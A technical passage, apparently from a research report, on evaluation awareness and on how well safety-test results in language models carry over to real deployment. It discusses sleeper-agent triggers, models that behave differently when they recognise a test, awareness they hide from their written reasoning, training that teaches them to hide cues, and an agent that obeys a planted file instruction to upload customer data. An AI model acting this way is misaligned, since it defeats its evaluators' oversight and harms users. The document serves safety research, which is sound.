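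Fine-tuning can't improve this bound either, because I(Z; R) depends on the prompts and training changes only the model. A useful version would replace the prompts with the features that the probe reads. That works for the next token, which the model computes from those features alone, but not for a whole answer, because the model computes each later token partly from its earlier layers, where the cue may still be present. For example, the sleeper agent's two answers begin with the same query and differ only several tokens later, in whether they delete the table. By then, the model can use information about the year from its earlier layers.

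The theorem as stated is also wrong, because Santos-Grueiro lets the loss depend on the regime as well as on the response. For example, suppose a model receives identical prompts in tests and in use, and always complies with harmful requests. The prompts contain no information about the regime, so I(Z; R) is 0 and the bound on the gap is 0. But the loss from complying might be 0 in a test, where nobody gets hurt, and B in use, so the true gap is B. The proof wrongly applies the loss from the test regime to both regimes. The theorem holds if the same response to the same prompt always has the same loss.

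### Hiding the test or making it irrelevant

Gradient reversal is meant to make a model unable to recognise a test. *Eval-unawareness ≠ Eval-invariance*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues for aiming instead at evaluation invariance, where a model behaves the same way even when it recognises a test. The post gives three reasons. First, models can already tell when somebody tampers with them, and they will soon recognise tests that seem realistic today. Second, a system capable of automating science would almost certainly recognise a test. Third, evaluators care about awareness only because it might change behaviour, so they ultimately need consistent behaviour.

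One commenter is less optimistic that a model can be trained to behave the same way in tests as in deployment. An AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe would presumably do so to achieve some goal in the world. Bad test results could lead developers to retrain it, which would interfere with that goal, so it would have a reason to behave differently in tests. Removing that reason would require solving most of what makes alignment hard.

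The same commenter thinks developers could make tests much more realistic, for example by replaying the deployment prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. This approach also has a limit, because deployment always comes after testing. A capable enough model could wait for an event that had not yet happened when the test was written, such as somebody factoring RSA-2048, a number that is still too large to factor. The commenter expects both approaches to fail eventually, so the remaining question is which one works for longer.

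Whether a model can be trained to ignore that it is being tested probably depends on why it treats tests differently. Further training might remove a habit left over from earlier training. But if behaving differently in tests serves one of the model's goals, that goal could sustain the behavior in situations the new training doesn't cover.

Without retraining a model, researchers can also suppress its awareness that it is being tested. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write Python type hints (optional notes about data types) in evaluations but not in deployment. They then made it act during evaluation as if it were deployed by adding a vector to its activations.

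Anthropic has used similar steering on its own models, according to *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, another forum post. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from awareness of being tested made it misbehave more often, so some of its good behaviour in tests evidently depended on recognising them. When Anthropic did the same to Claude Opus 4.5, the model mentioned testing less often but misbehaved about as much as before. This could mean that Opus 4.5 behaves consistently or, as one commenter suggests, that steering suppressed the mentions but not the awareness. Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research worries in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that any fix may make awareness less visible without making it less common.

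### Training for the same behaviour

Consistency training is a more direct way to get the same behaviour in both settings. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to a prompt containing an irrelevant cue as it would without the cue. They compared two methods. One trains the model on its own answers to the prompt without the cue, and the other trains its activations on the prompt with the cue to be closer to those on the prompt without it. Both reduced sycophancy equally well, but training on answers did more to stop jailbreaks.

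Like gradient reversal, the activation version makes features similar across two settings. But it pairs each prompt with its own clean copy, so it doesn't push the features of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones.

*Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* proposes a similar approach for tests, in which the model is trained on openly hypothetical scenarios and then trained to behave the same way in real ones. A commenter warns that if training rewards reasoning that reads as though there were no hints of a test, the model may learn to hide what it knows, because those hints are true information about its situation. Another commenter points out that the model might treat all of its training examples as tests. It would then already behave consistently on them, and training would have nothing to correct.

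*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that training can teach a model to hide what influences its answers, although it studied sycophancy and not test awareness. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B answered multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. After training on clean responses, the models mentioned the cue much less often, even when it still changed their answer. This also happened with kinds of cue absent from the training data.

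The proposed alternative, rate matching, bases the reward only on the model's final choice. Suppose a model picks the suggested answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% of the time without it. Each response that picks the suggested answer gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and every other response gets 0.35 × 0.40 = +0.14. Both rewards approach zero as the two rates converge. Mentioning the cue doesn't directly affect the reward, so the model has less reason to leave it out.

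Rate matching reduced cue-following at least as well as the standard method on kinds of cue that were not used in training. Neither model mentioned those cues significantly less often, though GPT OSS did mention the trained cue less. Imran and colleagues warn that the reward can still discourage mentions if mentioning a cue and following it nearly always occur together.

A developer could apply rate matching to test awareness by comparing how often the model misbehaves on test-like and deployment-like versions of the same task. The developer would have to choose which rate to aim for. Moving the test rate towards the deployment rate makes the test more informative, even if the model behaves badly in both settings. Moving both towards the lower rate makes the model safer on the training tasks, but gives little evidence of how it behaves on tasks that look different.

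Consistency training may also be less general than it looks. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of it, including rate matching, on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model was trained on 1,213 questions that began with a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". All four versions made the models less likely to follow wrong hints, but they reduced the influence of correct hints about as much, so the models had not learned to tell which hints to trust.

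The position of the hint also mattered. With Llama, the activation version removed 82% of the harmful effect of hints placed before the answer options, but only 17% for hints placed after them that had affected the original model about as strongly. Rate matching on Llama depended least on position. The attention heads that carried the hint's influence to the answer also remained in use. When Gupta and colleagues reset those heads to their values without the hint, 60% to 91% of the remaining errors disappeared. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

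These results suggest two problems with training a model to ignore signs that it is being tested. The model might learn to ignore "this is a benchmark" at the top of a prompt but still react to the same words in a file halfway through a task. It might also respond less to information it should use, such as whether a command will run in a sandbox or on a hospital's live server. Santos-Grueiro also acknowledges that regime-blind training could harm tasks that legitimately depend on the setting.

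Another approach leaves the model aware that it is being tested and tries to change how it responds. *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* describes fine-tuning models on synthetic documents about helping evaluators accurately judge how a model behaves in deployment. This closed 70% to 100% of the gap between test and deployment behaviour in five of seven settings. In the other two, it did no better than training on unrelated documents. With GPT-4.1-mini, the gap fell from 5% to 0, and documents that encouraged the opposite attitude raised it to 20%. A model with a smaller gap isn't necessarily safe, because it could misbehave equally often in testing and deployment, but a test would then reveal the misbehaviour.

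### Awareness that models keep to themselves

All these methods need a way to check whether they worked. The easiest is to count how often a model mentions testing in its written reasoning, but OpenAI warns that reasoning about oversight may not stay readable as training continues.

The count can be misleading. In the AISI tests that IAPS cites, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated less often than Opus 4.5 but recognised evaluations more often. The rise in recognition may have been much larger than IAPS reports. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that it went from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6 when AISI asked the models after an interaction.

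Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in six open models. In each one, a linear probe separated evaluation prompts from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But another language model that checked the responses for signs of awareness found none in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The probe's score on a prompt also hardly predicted whether the model would mention testing, with a correlation below 0.19 at every layer. Some of this mismatch may come from the probe, which compared questions from an honesty benchmark with ordinary chats and could have picked up differences unrelated to awareness.

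A model's awareness that it is being tested can affect its behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026), in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to use more type hints in evaluations. They resampled the models' reasoning until they could detect no mention of testing. One model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in evaluations than in deployment, and a smaller one 65.3 points more often. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that steering a model's activations towards recognising a test made it behave more as it does in tests, without a matching increase in mentions of testing. Researchers had trained the models in both studies to treat tests differently, so the results don't show how often unmentioned awareness affects behaviour in ordinary models.

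Donnelly and colleagues built a model to check whether other tools can detect when a model recognises an evaluation without saying so. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a symbol to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, but not to mention testing in its written reasoning. The symbol therefore marks each prompt that the model recognised as an evaluation. With a system prompt that reminded the model of this habit, the symbol appeared on 99.7% of exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, 14.8% of real chats and 5.0% of HarmBench's harmful requests. Telling the model that it was in an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%.

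Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations before it appeared. The best linear probe reached a median AUROC of 0.66 across four datasets. A method that translates activations into likely words reached 0.72, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.63. On one dataset, none of these did clearly better than chance.

This is discouraging for regime-blind training, which uses a probe both to train the model and to judge the result. A developer could train the model until the probe fails and the model stops mentioning testing, and still not know whether it recognises tests. A probe can also fail while the information it looks for is still there. The only direct check would be to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use.

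### An adapted model is a new model

Suppose a model fails on 2% of evaluation prompts, and its developer then trains it to ignore test cues. The training changes the model's weights and may change its failure rate, so the developer has to repeat the safety tests, along with any capability tests that matter. Some of the prompts have to be new, because those used in the training can no longer serve as independent tests.

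Even small amounts of training can have unexpected effects. In a study by Gupta and colleagues, the Gemma model answered "D" to 54% of ordinary questions after rate matching. This made it look better at resisting hints than it was, since a model that nearly always answers D will rarely follow a hint that the answer is B. Gupta and colleagues also found that merging the trained adapters into the model's lower-precision weights, a routine step before release, changed the results of 48 of 51 trained models by more than a tolerance they had set in advance. They cite earlier work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

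Tools for measuring awareness may also need rechecking after training. Heidari and colleagues compared versions of the Olmo3 models saved at different stages of training. They found that the directions separating tests from deployment before and after the first stage of fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model, where 1 would mean no change. Later stages hardly moved the direction, but steering along it had a stronger effect at each stage. So even if a probe still works after retraining, an intervention built on it may not have the same effect as before. Donnelly and colleagues had fitted their probes to Qwen3.5-27B before its special training, which may be one reason the probes did so poorly afterwards.

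A developer could use the adapted or steered version only for testing and release the original model unchanged. The test results would then predict the original's behavior in deployment only if the altered model behaves in tests as the original does in use. Checking this requires data from deployment.

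## Where does the invariance assumption fail for language models?

Domain-adversarial training assumes that a network can do its task with features that look the same in both domains. That is often reasonable for images, since the background colour of a photographed digit doesn't change which digit it is. For language models, the assumption combines several claims. The source of an input must have no bearing on the right answer. If the domain classifier performs at chance, information about the source must be gone from everywhere the model could read it. The two domains must contain comparable inputs, and deployment traffic must stay much the same after training. Each claim can fail separately, and more data or a stronger domain classifier would fix only some of the failures.

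### The setting can determine the right answer

Suppose a user writes, "Reset the password for j.smith and send me the new one." If the developer has stated in the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) that the user is a verified administrator at a company help desk, the model should comply. If the same message reaches the public chatbot on the company's website, complying would give a stranger access to the account. The consequences of a request also depend on the model's tools. Asked to "delete the old backups," a chat model without tools can only explain how, while an agent with server access could destroy the only copy of something.

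If the input includes the system prompt and the available tools, each input has the same right answer in evaluation and deployment, so the two domains differ only by covariate shift. But many benchmark prompts are bare requests, while deployed products add a system prompt and tool descriptions to each message. These additions identify the domain, so gradient reversal weakens them in the features. The features still contain the wording of the request, but the right answer to the same wording differs between the domains. This turns covariate shift into conditional shift, as with the questions about medicine doses.

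A classifier that ignores the setting can make far more errors in deployment than in evaluation. Suppose 90% of the password requests in the evaluation set come from strangers, because testers wrote them as attacks, while 99% of those in deployment come from administrators. A classifier that uses the setting can get every case right. Without it, the best rule on the evaluation set is to treat every password request as harmful, which is wrong 10% of the time there and 99% of the time in deployment. Treating every request as harmless would be wrong only 1% of the time in deployment, but each of those errors would give a stranger access to an account.

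Matching the domains separately within each label does not solve this, because the help-desk system prompt still shows that a harmless message comes from deployment. Training therefore still pushes the model to discard information about that prompt.

Some loss is unavoidable even if the setting never determines the answer. Luo and Ren proved that when harmful requests are more common in one domain, features cannot match across domains both overall and within each label without losing information about harm. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for linear scores, which are weighted sums of the features. Suppose a score averages 1 on harmful inputs and 0 on harmless ones in both domains. If 50% of evaluation prompts and 0.1% of deployment traffic are harmful, the overall average is 0.5 in evaluation and 0.001 in deployment. Erasing all linear information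 about the domain makes these averages equal, so the score either stops separating harmful from harmless inputs or starts to differ between domains for inputs with the same label.

In the simplest version of the second outcome, the averages for harmless and harmful prompts stay at 0 and 1 in traffic but drop to −0.499 and 0.501 in the evaluation set. A developer who sets the threshold halfway between the evaluation averages, at 0.001, would then flag about half of all harmless traffic.

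He and colleagues tested their theory on images, including chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Erasing the tube from the features overall made the diagnosis less accurate, and the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Erasing it only within each diagnosis restored most of the lost performance. To do the same for safety data, a developer would need harm labels for the traffic, which are missing.

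### Information can survive a defeated classifier

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) checked whether gradient reversal removes the information it targets. They trained small networks on about 160,000 tweets to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They used gradient reversal to try to remove the tweet author's race (inferred partly from dialect), gender or age from the features. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

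During training, the adversarial classifier's accuracy fell to about 50% and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the features and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy.

| Task | Attribute | Without gradient reversal | With gradient reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
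| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Gradient reversal removed some of the information, but very little for gender and age. On tweets not used in training, the fresh classifier did even better at predicting race from the sentiment features, at 59.7%.

One likely reason for the difference is that a fresh classifier learns from fixed features, while the original has to learn from features that keep changing, partly because the feature extractor is trained to fool it. The original classifier's accuracy during training therefore reflects how well it is keeping up with those changes more than what information the features contain.

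A stronger adversary helped somewhat. Using five adversarial classifiers at once lowered the fresh classifier's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the network could not learn its main task. Raising λ to 5 also stopped it from learning sentiment. No setting worked best for every attribute, and none removed all the information about the attributes.

Skewed data made the problem worse. When 80% of the tweets with one sentiment came from one racial group and 80% of those with the other sentiment came from the other group, the fresh classifier reached 60.6%. Giving the adversary a larger hidden layer raised this to between 63.8% and 69.4%. Safety data are probably skewed in a similar way, because harmful requests are much more common in evaluations than in deployment.

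Later methods for concept erasure, which edits features to remove a chosen attribute, come with a proof. LEACE, from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, guarantees that no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than one that gives the same answer to every input. This holds for any convex loss, including the usual one for training classifiers. They prove that the guarantee is equivalent to a simple condition, that the features have the same average in every group. LEACE meets the condition with the edit

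r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average feature vector. W rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P picks out the directions that correlate with the attribute (a single direction for two domains), and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. This is the linear edit that meets the condition while changing the features least.

LEACE also removes much less from a model's features than its predecessors. An older method removed 360 dimensions from the features of the language model BERT and still left some information about parts of speech, whereas LEACE removed 17. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) also found LEACE more precise. Erasing gender from BERT's features of short biographies lowered the accuracy of predicting the person's profession only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

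The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose a feature is −1 for half of the evaluation prompts, +1 for the other half and 0 for all deployment traffic. It averages 0 in both domains, so the condition holds, but a classifier that squares the feature separates the domains perfectly. The guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the edit, so a linear classifier may still detect a difference between the domains in new traffic.

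Methods for hiding attributes from nonlinear classifiers have improved quickly. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that on BERT the best earlier methods left race or gender 8 to 14 points more predictable than chance. Their method, Obliviator, repeatedly transforms the features to reduce a measure of statistical dependence that also captures nonlinear relationships. It made the attributes almost as hard to predict as chance, but it reduced accuracy on the main task, and the loss grew as they skewed the data.

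*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) presents a method that removes an attribute while losing less of the other information. It trains an encoder to produce features that are independent of the attribute, and a decoder to reconstruct the original features from the new ones and the attribute. If the reconstruction is perfect, the new features must contain everything in the originals except the attribute. In tests on BERT representations of biographies, when gender prediction was close to chance, professions could still be predicted with about 74% accuracy, compared with 56% for Obliviator, or 61% when Obliviator could also use the profession labels.

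So there is a much better eraser than gradient reversal for features that stay fixed, but its proof assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else in the input. Simai and colleagues point out that without independence, some of the content worth keeping may reveal the attribute, so a method cannot keep all of the content and fully erase the attribute. Small departures from independence did little harm in a simulation, but the departure in safety data is unlikely to be small, since topic, length and harmfulness all help to identify an evaluation prompt.

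It may be impossible to fully erase the test cue by fine-tuning the language model itself. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports that an attacker with full access to a model can usually reconstruct a prompt from the model's last-layer features. It also argues that different prompts will still produce different features after fine-tuning, unless the architecture changes fundamentally. If so, the fine-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama still contained the test cue even when the probe performed at chance, and training had only made the cue harder to read. Santos-Grueiro treats a probe at chance as a practical criterion, not as proof of erasure. The cue would be harmless if no part of the model could read it, but a small probe's failure to read it does not show that the rest of the model can't.

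### Attention provides other routes

In that experiment, the probe read a single vector, the final layer's output at the last token of the prompt. A model with 32 layers produces 32,000 layer-output vectors for a 1,000-token prompt.

That vector determines only the first token of the answer. To choose the second, a transformer adds the first token to the text and computes a new vector in each layer. Attention lets each of these new vectors draw on the vectors of all earlier tokens in the layer below. Every layer can therefore still use a word such as "benchmark" from the first line of the prompt when the model writes the 500th token of its answer.

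Those later steps don't use the vector that the probe reads, because it comes from the final layer and no higher layer takes it as input. Gradient reversal also adjusts the lower layers, but only insofar as they affect that vector.

Whether researchers find a cue can depend on where in the model they look. In one of the six models that Heidari and colleagues studied, Nemotron3-49B, a probe at the last token distinguished evaluation from deployment only in the first few layers and was near chance in the rest. With a similar probe in a late layer, the cue would have appeared to be absent before any adversarial training began. They built each probe from only 16 pairs of prompts, so a better probe might have detected more.

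Later layers can also rebuild information removed from an earlier one. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed linear information about parts of speech from one layer of a language model and trained new probes on the layers above. In one version of the experiment, when they removed the information from any of the first seven layers, the new probes scored only about 6 to 13 points below normal.

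*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) studied a different signal in Pythia-70M, a very small language model that had memorised several texts. Removing the direction that a probe used to detect memorisation cut the probe's signal in the fourth layer from 0.643 to 0.161, but the signal had partly recovered by the sixth. The model still recited the memorised text almost as confidently as before, so a different direction evidently produced the recitation.

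A developer could respond by removing the cue at every layer. Belrose and colleagues did this for parts of speech, fitting LEACE to the first layer, passing the edited features to the second, fitting LEACE again, and so on. The order matters because each edit changes the features in later layers. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. A predictor that uses only token frequencies has a loss of 2.90.

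Erasing signs of a test might do much less damage than erasing parts of speech, which are central to language. But the vectors in the lowest layer represent the tokens of the prompt. If no vector at any position or layer contained information about the system prompt, the model could not follow it. Removing the cue from every vector would amount to deleting it from the input, along with any useful information it contains about the setting.

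### Some traffic has no counterpart in the evaluation set

A coding agent might work for 60 steps, reading bug reports, editing files and running tests. At step 41 it opens a file containing a hidden instruction to upload the customer list, and at step 42 it obeys. An evaluation set of single requests contains nothing similar.

Matching the domains still requires this session to have the same features as some evaluation prompt. Since nearly all of the session is ordinary programming, training might give it the features of a harmless coding question. The domain classifier would then perform at chance, and the safety classifier would label the session harmless. Giving it the features of a harmful request would satisfy the objective equally well, and no label in the training data shows which match is correct. Zhao and colleagues' counterexample shows the same ambiguity when each input is a single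 number.

Training on the evaluation labels may also not make the feature extractor detect the kind of harm that occurs in the session. The harm in a single request is usually in what the user asks for, whereas in the session the user asked for something reasonable and the harm lies in the relation between a file at one step and an action at the next. A feature extractor can get every evaluation label right without representing that relation.

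A developer can't tell from a domain classifier's accuracy whether the evaluation set has this problem. The classifier might identify the source perfectly because every evaluation prompt ends with a full stop, and removing the full stops would then bring the domains closer together without losing anything. It might also do so because only deployment traffic contains long sequences of tool calls, and removing the traces of those calls from the features would remove the evidence needed to judge the session. Accuracy is 100% in both cases, so someone has to look at the inputs to find out which differences matter.

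More data can fix this failure, at least for kinds of input the developer knows about. For example, training on long prompts helped one of Google DeepMind's probes catch long attacks. For agentic sessions, the developer would need both harmless and harmful examples, and judging each one might mean reading dozens of steps. No evaluation set can include sessions that depend on tools, products or attacks that do not exist yet.

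### Deployment traffic is not one domain

The target domain in a domain-adaptation experiment is usually a fixed dataset, but deployment traffic comes from many groups of people and changes over time. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used the LENS evaluation framework to measure how much these differences affect model performance.

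Their data came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They kept the first message and response of 479,000 English conversations and divided them in three ways: by time into twelve consecutive periods, by region, and by how early users had joined and how many messages those users sent per day. They fine-tuned three open base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of the 27 resulting training sets, producing 81 models.

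They then set up 192 comparisons. For example, a model trained on prompts from Tokyo and a model trained on prompts from California would both answer new prompts from California. For changes over time, the two training sets overlapped, because the matched model was trained on all prompts up to the test period and the other only on those up to an earlier date. GPT-4o judged which answer was better on 100 prompts per comparison for each base model.

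The table gives the results for the mismatched model. MAUVE measures the similarity between collections of text on a scale from 0 to 1, and two random samples of WildChat scored 0.96.

| What differed | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarize these results as an average loss of 73%, meaning that the mismatched models lost an average of 73% of their head-to-head comparisons. This is not a 73% fall in accuracy, since a model could lose most comparisons while giving answers that are only slightly worse.

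Time had a modest effect. The older models won almost as often as they lost, though the gap tended to widen as the training data grew older. User groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, as measured by MAUVE, yet the mismatched models lost nearly 50 times as often as they won. Overlap in training data between periods explains part of this contrast, but such one-sided results are surprising for models that started from the same base and differed in only about 10,000 training examples. The ranking of the three kinds of shift is therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

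LENS tested instruction following rather than safety, so it doesn't estimate how much performance a safety classifier would lose. It also used only opening messages, and agentic sessions could vary much more. But it does show that the "deployment traffic" in a training run comes from particular users over a particular period. In a small manual sample, later prompts tended to be longer and to include more formatting instructions, and heavy users often reused templates. Features that match the training run's traffic on average may not match traffic from a later period or a new group of customers.

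A developer can handle gradual change, but has to keep collecting traffic and repeating the adaptation. Attackers are harder to handle because they change their prompts in response to what the classifier blocks. Traffic collected before the classifier went into use can't contain the revised prompts.

### Repairs can conflict

A stronger domain classifier, or several at different layers and positions, would leave less information about the source in the features. A fresh classifier trained on the frozen features would show how much remains, and erasure methods with better guarantees could remove more. But the more thoroughly training removes signs of the source, the more it also removes information about the user's role, the system prompt and the tools. Training against a perfect domain classifier would leave too little of this information for the model to answer safely, though a weak one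 may leave enough. Strengthening the classifier cannot solve this problem because the objective does not distinguish misleading cues from relevant ones.

Better evaluation data could avoid the conflict. If evaluation prompts came with the system prompts, roles and tools found in deployment, in similar proportions, the setting would no longer identify the domain, and gradient reversal would not push the model to discard it. The same work would add agentic sessions and other missing kinds of input, and leave fewer differences between the domains for gradient reversal to remove.

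## Can a failure rate measured in tests be converted into a deployment rate?

A model can respond to each prompt the same way in tests and in deployment and still have very different failure rates, because a failure rate also depends on how often each kind of prompt occurs.

Suppose an evaluation set consists of 60% explicit requests for something harmful, 30% ambiguous requests and 10% ordinary ones. The tested model fails on 10% of the explicit requests, 4% of the ambiguous ones and 0.1% of the ordinary ones. Its failure rate on the whole set is

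0.6 × 10% + 0.3 × 4% + 0.1 × 0.1% = 7.21%

In deployment traffic, 0.1% of prompts are explicit, 1.9% are ambiguous and 98% are ordinary. The same model then has a failure rate of

0.001 × 10% + 0.019 × 4% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 0.18%

The deployment failure rate is 39 times lower than the test rate. Explicit requests cause 83% of the failures in the test but only 5% of those in deployment, where more than half come from ordinary prompts. Fixing every failure on explicit requests would therefore lower the test rate from 7.21% to 1.21%, but the deployment rate only from 0.18% to 0.17%.

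Invariant features do not correct for this. The example already assumes the most that gradient reversal could provide, a perfect grader and a model that ignores the setting, and the two rates still differ by a factor of 39. To convert one rate into the other, the developer needs to know how common each kind of prompt is in traffic.

### Weighting the test prompts

Importance weighting counts each test prompt in proportion to how much more common its kind is in deployment than in the test. The weight of a prompt x is

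w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x)

where P_T is the distribution of deployment traffic and P_S that of the evaluation set. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits the approach to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. In the example, the weights are as follows.

| Kind of prompt | Share of tests | Share of traffic | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 60% | 0.1% | 0.0017 |
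| Ambiguous | 30% | 1.9% | 0.063 |
| Ordinary | 10% | 98% | 9.8 |

Multiplying each failure by its weight before averaging turns 7.21% into 0.18%, the correct deployment rate. This assumes covariate shift, which here means that the model fails equally often on the same prompt in tests and in deployment. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the weighted rate will be too low, even if the weights are accurate.

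Real prompts do not arrive sorted into three kinds, so the developer has to estimate the weights. One way is to train a domain classifier that gives each prompt a probability d of coming from traffic. The odds d/(1 − d) show how much more likely the prompt is to come from traffic than from the evaluation set, but they also reflect how many prompts of each sort were in the training data. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the corrected formula, which for n_S test prompts and n_T traffic prompts is

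w(x) = (n_S / n_T) × d(x) / (1 − d(x))

The training data contain 1,000 test prompts, of which 100 are ordinary, and 100,000 messages from traffic, of which 98,000 are ordinary. A perfectly calibrated classifier gives an ordinary prompt d = 98,000 / 98,100, or 0.99898. The odds are 980, and multiplying them by 1,000 / 100,000 gives the weight of 9.8.

Gradient reversal makes this classifier useless. If the features match perfectly across domains, the classifier can use only the sample sizes, so it gives every prompt the same probability, 100,000 / 101,000. The odds are then 100 for every prompt, every weight is 1, and the estimated deployment rate is again 7.21%. To use both methods, a developer would have to train a separate domain classifier on features that still reveal the domain.

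The classifier must also produce accurate probabilities, which is harder than guessing the domain correctly. If it gave ordinary prompts a probability of 0.9995 instead of 0.99898, the odds would be 1,999 and the weight 20, about double the right value. *KMM-CP* (2026) warns of this sensitivity and of erratic weights when the two domains barely overlap. It instead uses kernel mean matching, which needs no classifier and computes weights that make the average features of the source match those of the target. Another option is to cap the weights. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) proves that a good enough domain classifier yields usable weights once they are capped. In the example, though, a cap of 5 would halve the contribution of ordinary prompts, which account for most failures in deployment.

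### What the weighted tests are worth

Weighting moves most of the influence to a few prompts. The effective sample size measures the resulting loss of information:

ESS = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the actual number of prompts when all weights are equal. In the example, the weights of the 1,000 test prompts sum to 1,000 and the squared weights sum to about 9,605, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 9,605, or about 104. Nearly all of that comes from the 100 ordinary prompts. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that the standard error of a weighted estimate shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size. The standard error here is therefore about three times as large as it would be with an effective sample size of 1,000.

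The estimate is even less reliable when failures are rare. A model that fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts will pass all 100 ordinary prompts in the test about 90% of the time. The weighted estimate is then around 0.09%, half the true rate of 0.18%, because it includes only failures on explicit and ambiguous prompts. If the model fails on one ordinary prompt, that failure adds almost a full percentage point and the estimate rises to about 1.07%, nearly six times the true rate.

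If the tests lack a kind of traffic, P_S is zero for it, and its weight is undefined because the formula divides by P_S. An evaluation set built from AdvBench and HarmBench, which Kaur found to have little in common with ordinary traffic, would leave most of the deployment rate unmeasured. The weighted average would still give a number, but only for the traffic that resembles the benchmarks.

The effective sample size does not reveal this problem, since the developer calculates it only from prompts in the test. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, had a similar difficulty evaluating five versions of a chatbot on 4,961 prompts. They weighted each logged response from one version by how much more likely another version was to write it. At first the effective sample size was below 1% of the actual sample size. Smoothing the weights raised it above 80%, but the weighted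 estimates still ranked pairs of versions correctly only 47% of the time, about the same as chance.

Landesberg and Narayan trace the failure to poor coverage: the logged data contain too few of the responses typical of the target, and smoothing the weights cannot add them. If a region contains a share α of the target and a share β of the logged data, the standard error grows at least in proportion to α/√β. In the running example, ordinary prompts make up 98% of the target and 10% of the logged data, so the factor is 3.1. If only one test prompt in 1,000 were ordinary, it would be 31. In Landesberg and Narayan's data, only 19% to 49% of the logged responses fell in the region typical of a meaningfully different version, and they were also distributed differently within that region.

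Running each version on the prompts and grading its new responses worked, ranking 94% of pairs correctly. Generating text takes so little compute that a developer rarely needs to infer a new model's behaviour from an old model's answers. Similarly, a developer with access to traffic can draw test prompts directly from it, which gives every prompt a weight of 1.

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) defines a deployment-weighted score for developers who know the mix of their traffic but can afford few trusted labels. The score combines those labels with cheaper automatic ones. It still assumes covariate shift and requires the labelled data to include every kind of prompt in the traffic.

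### When the grader makes mistakes

Nobody can read a million responses, so developers usually count failures with a grader. When failures are rare, even a good grader can produce a badly wrong rate. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and the grader detects 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses. It then flags

0.001 × 90% + 0.999 × 1% = 1.09%

of all responses, about eleven times the true rate.

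Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Restated for failures, it is

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

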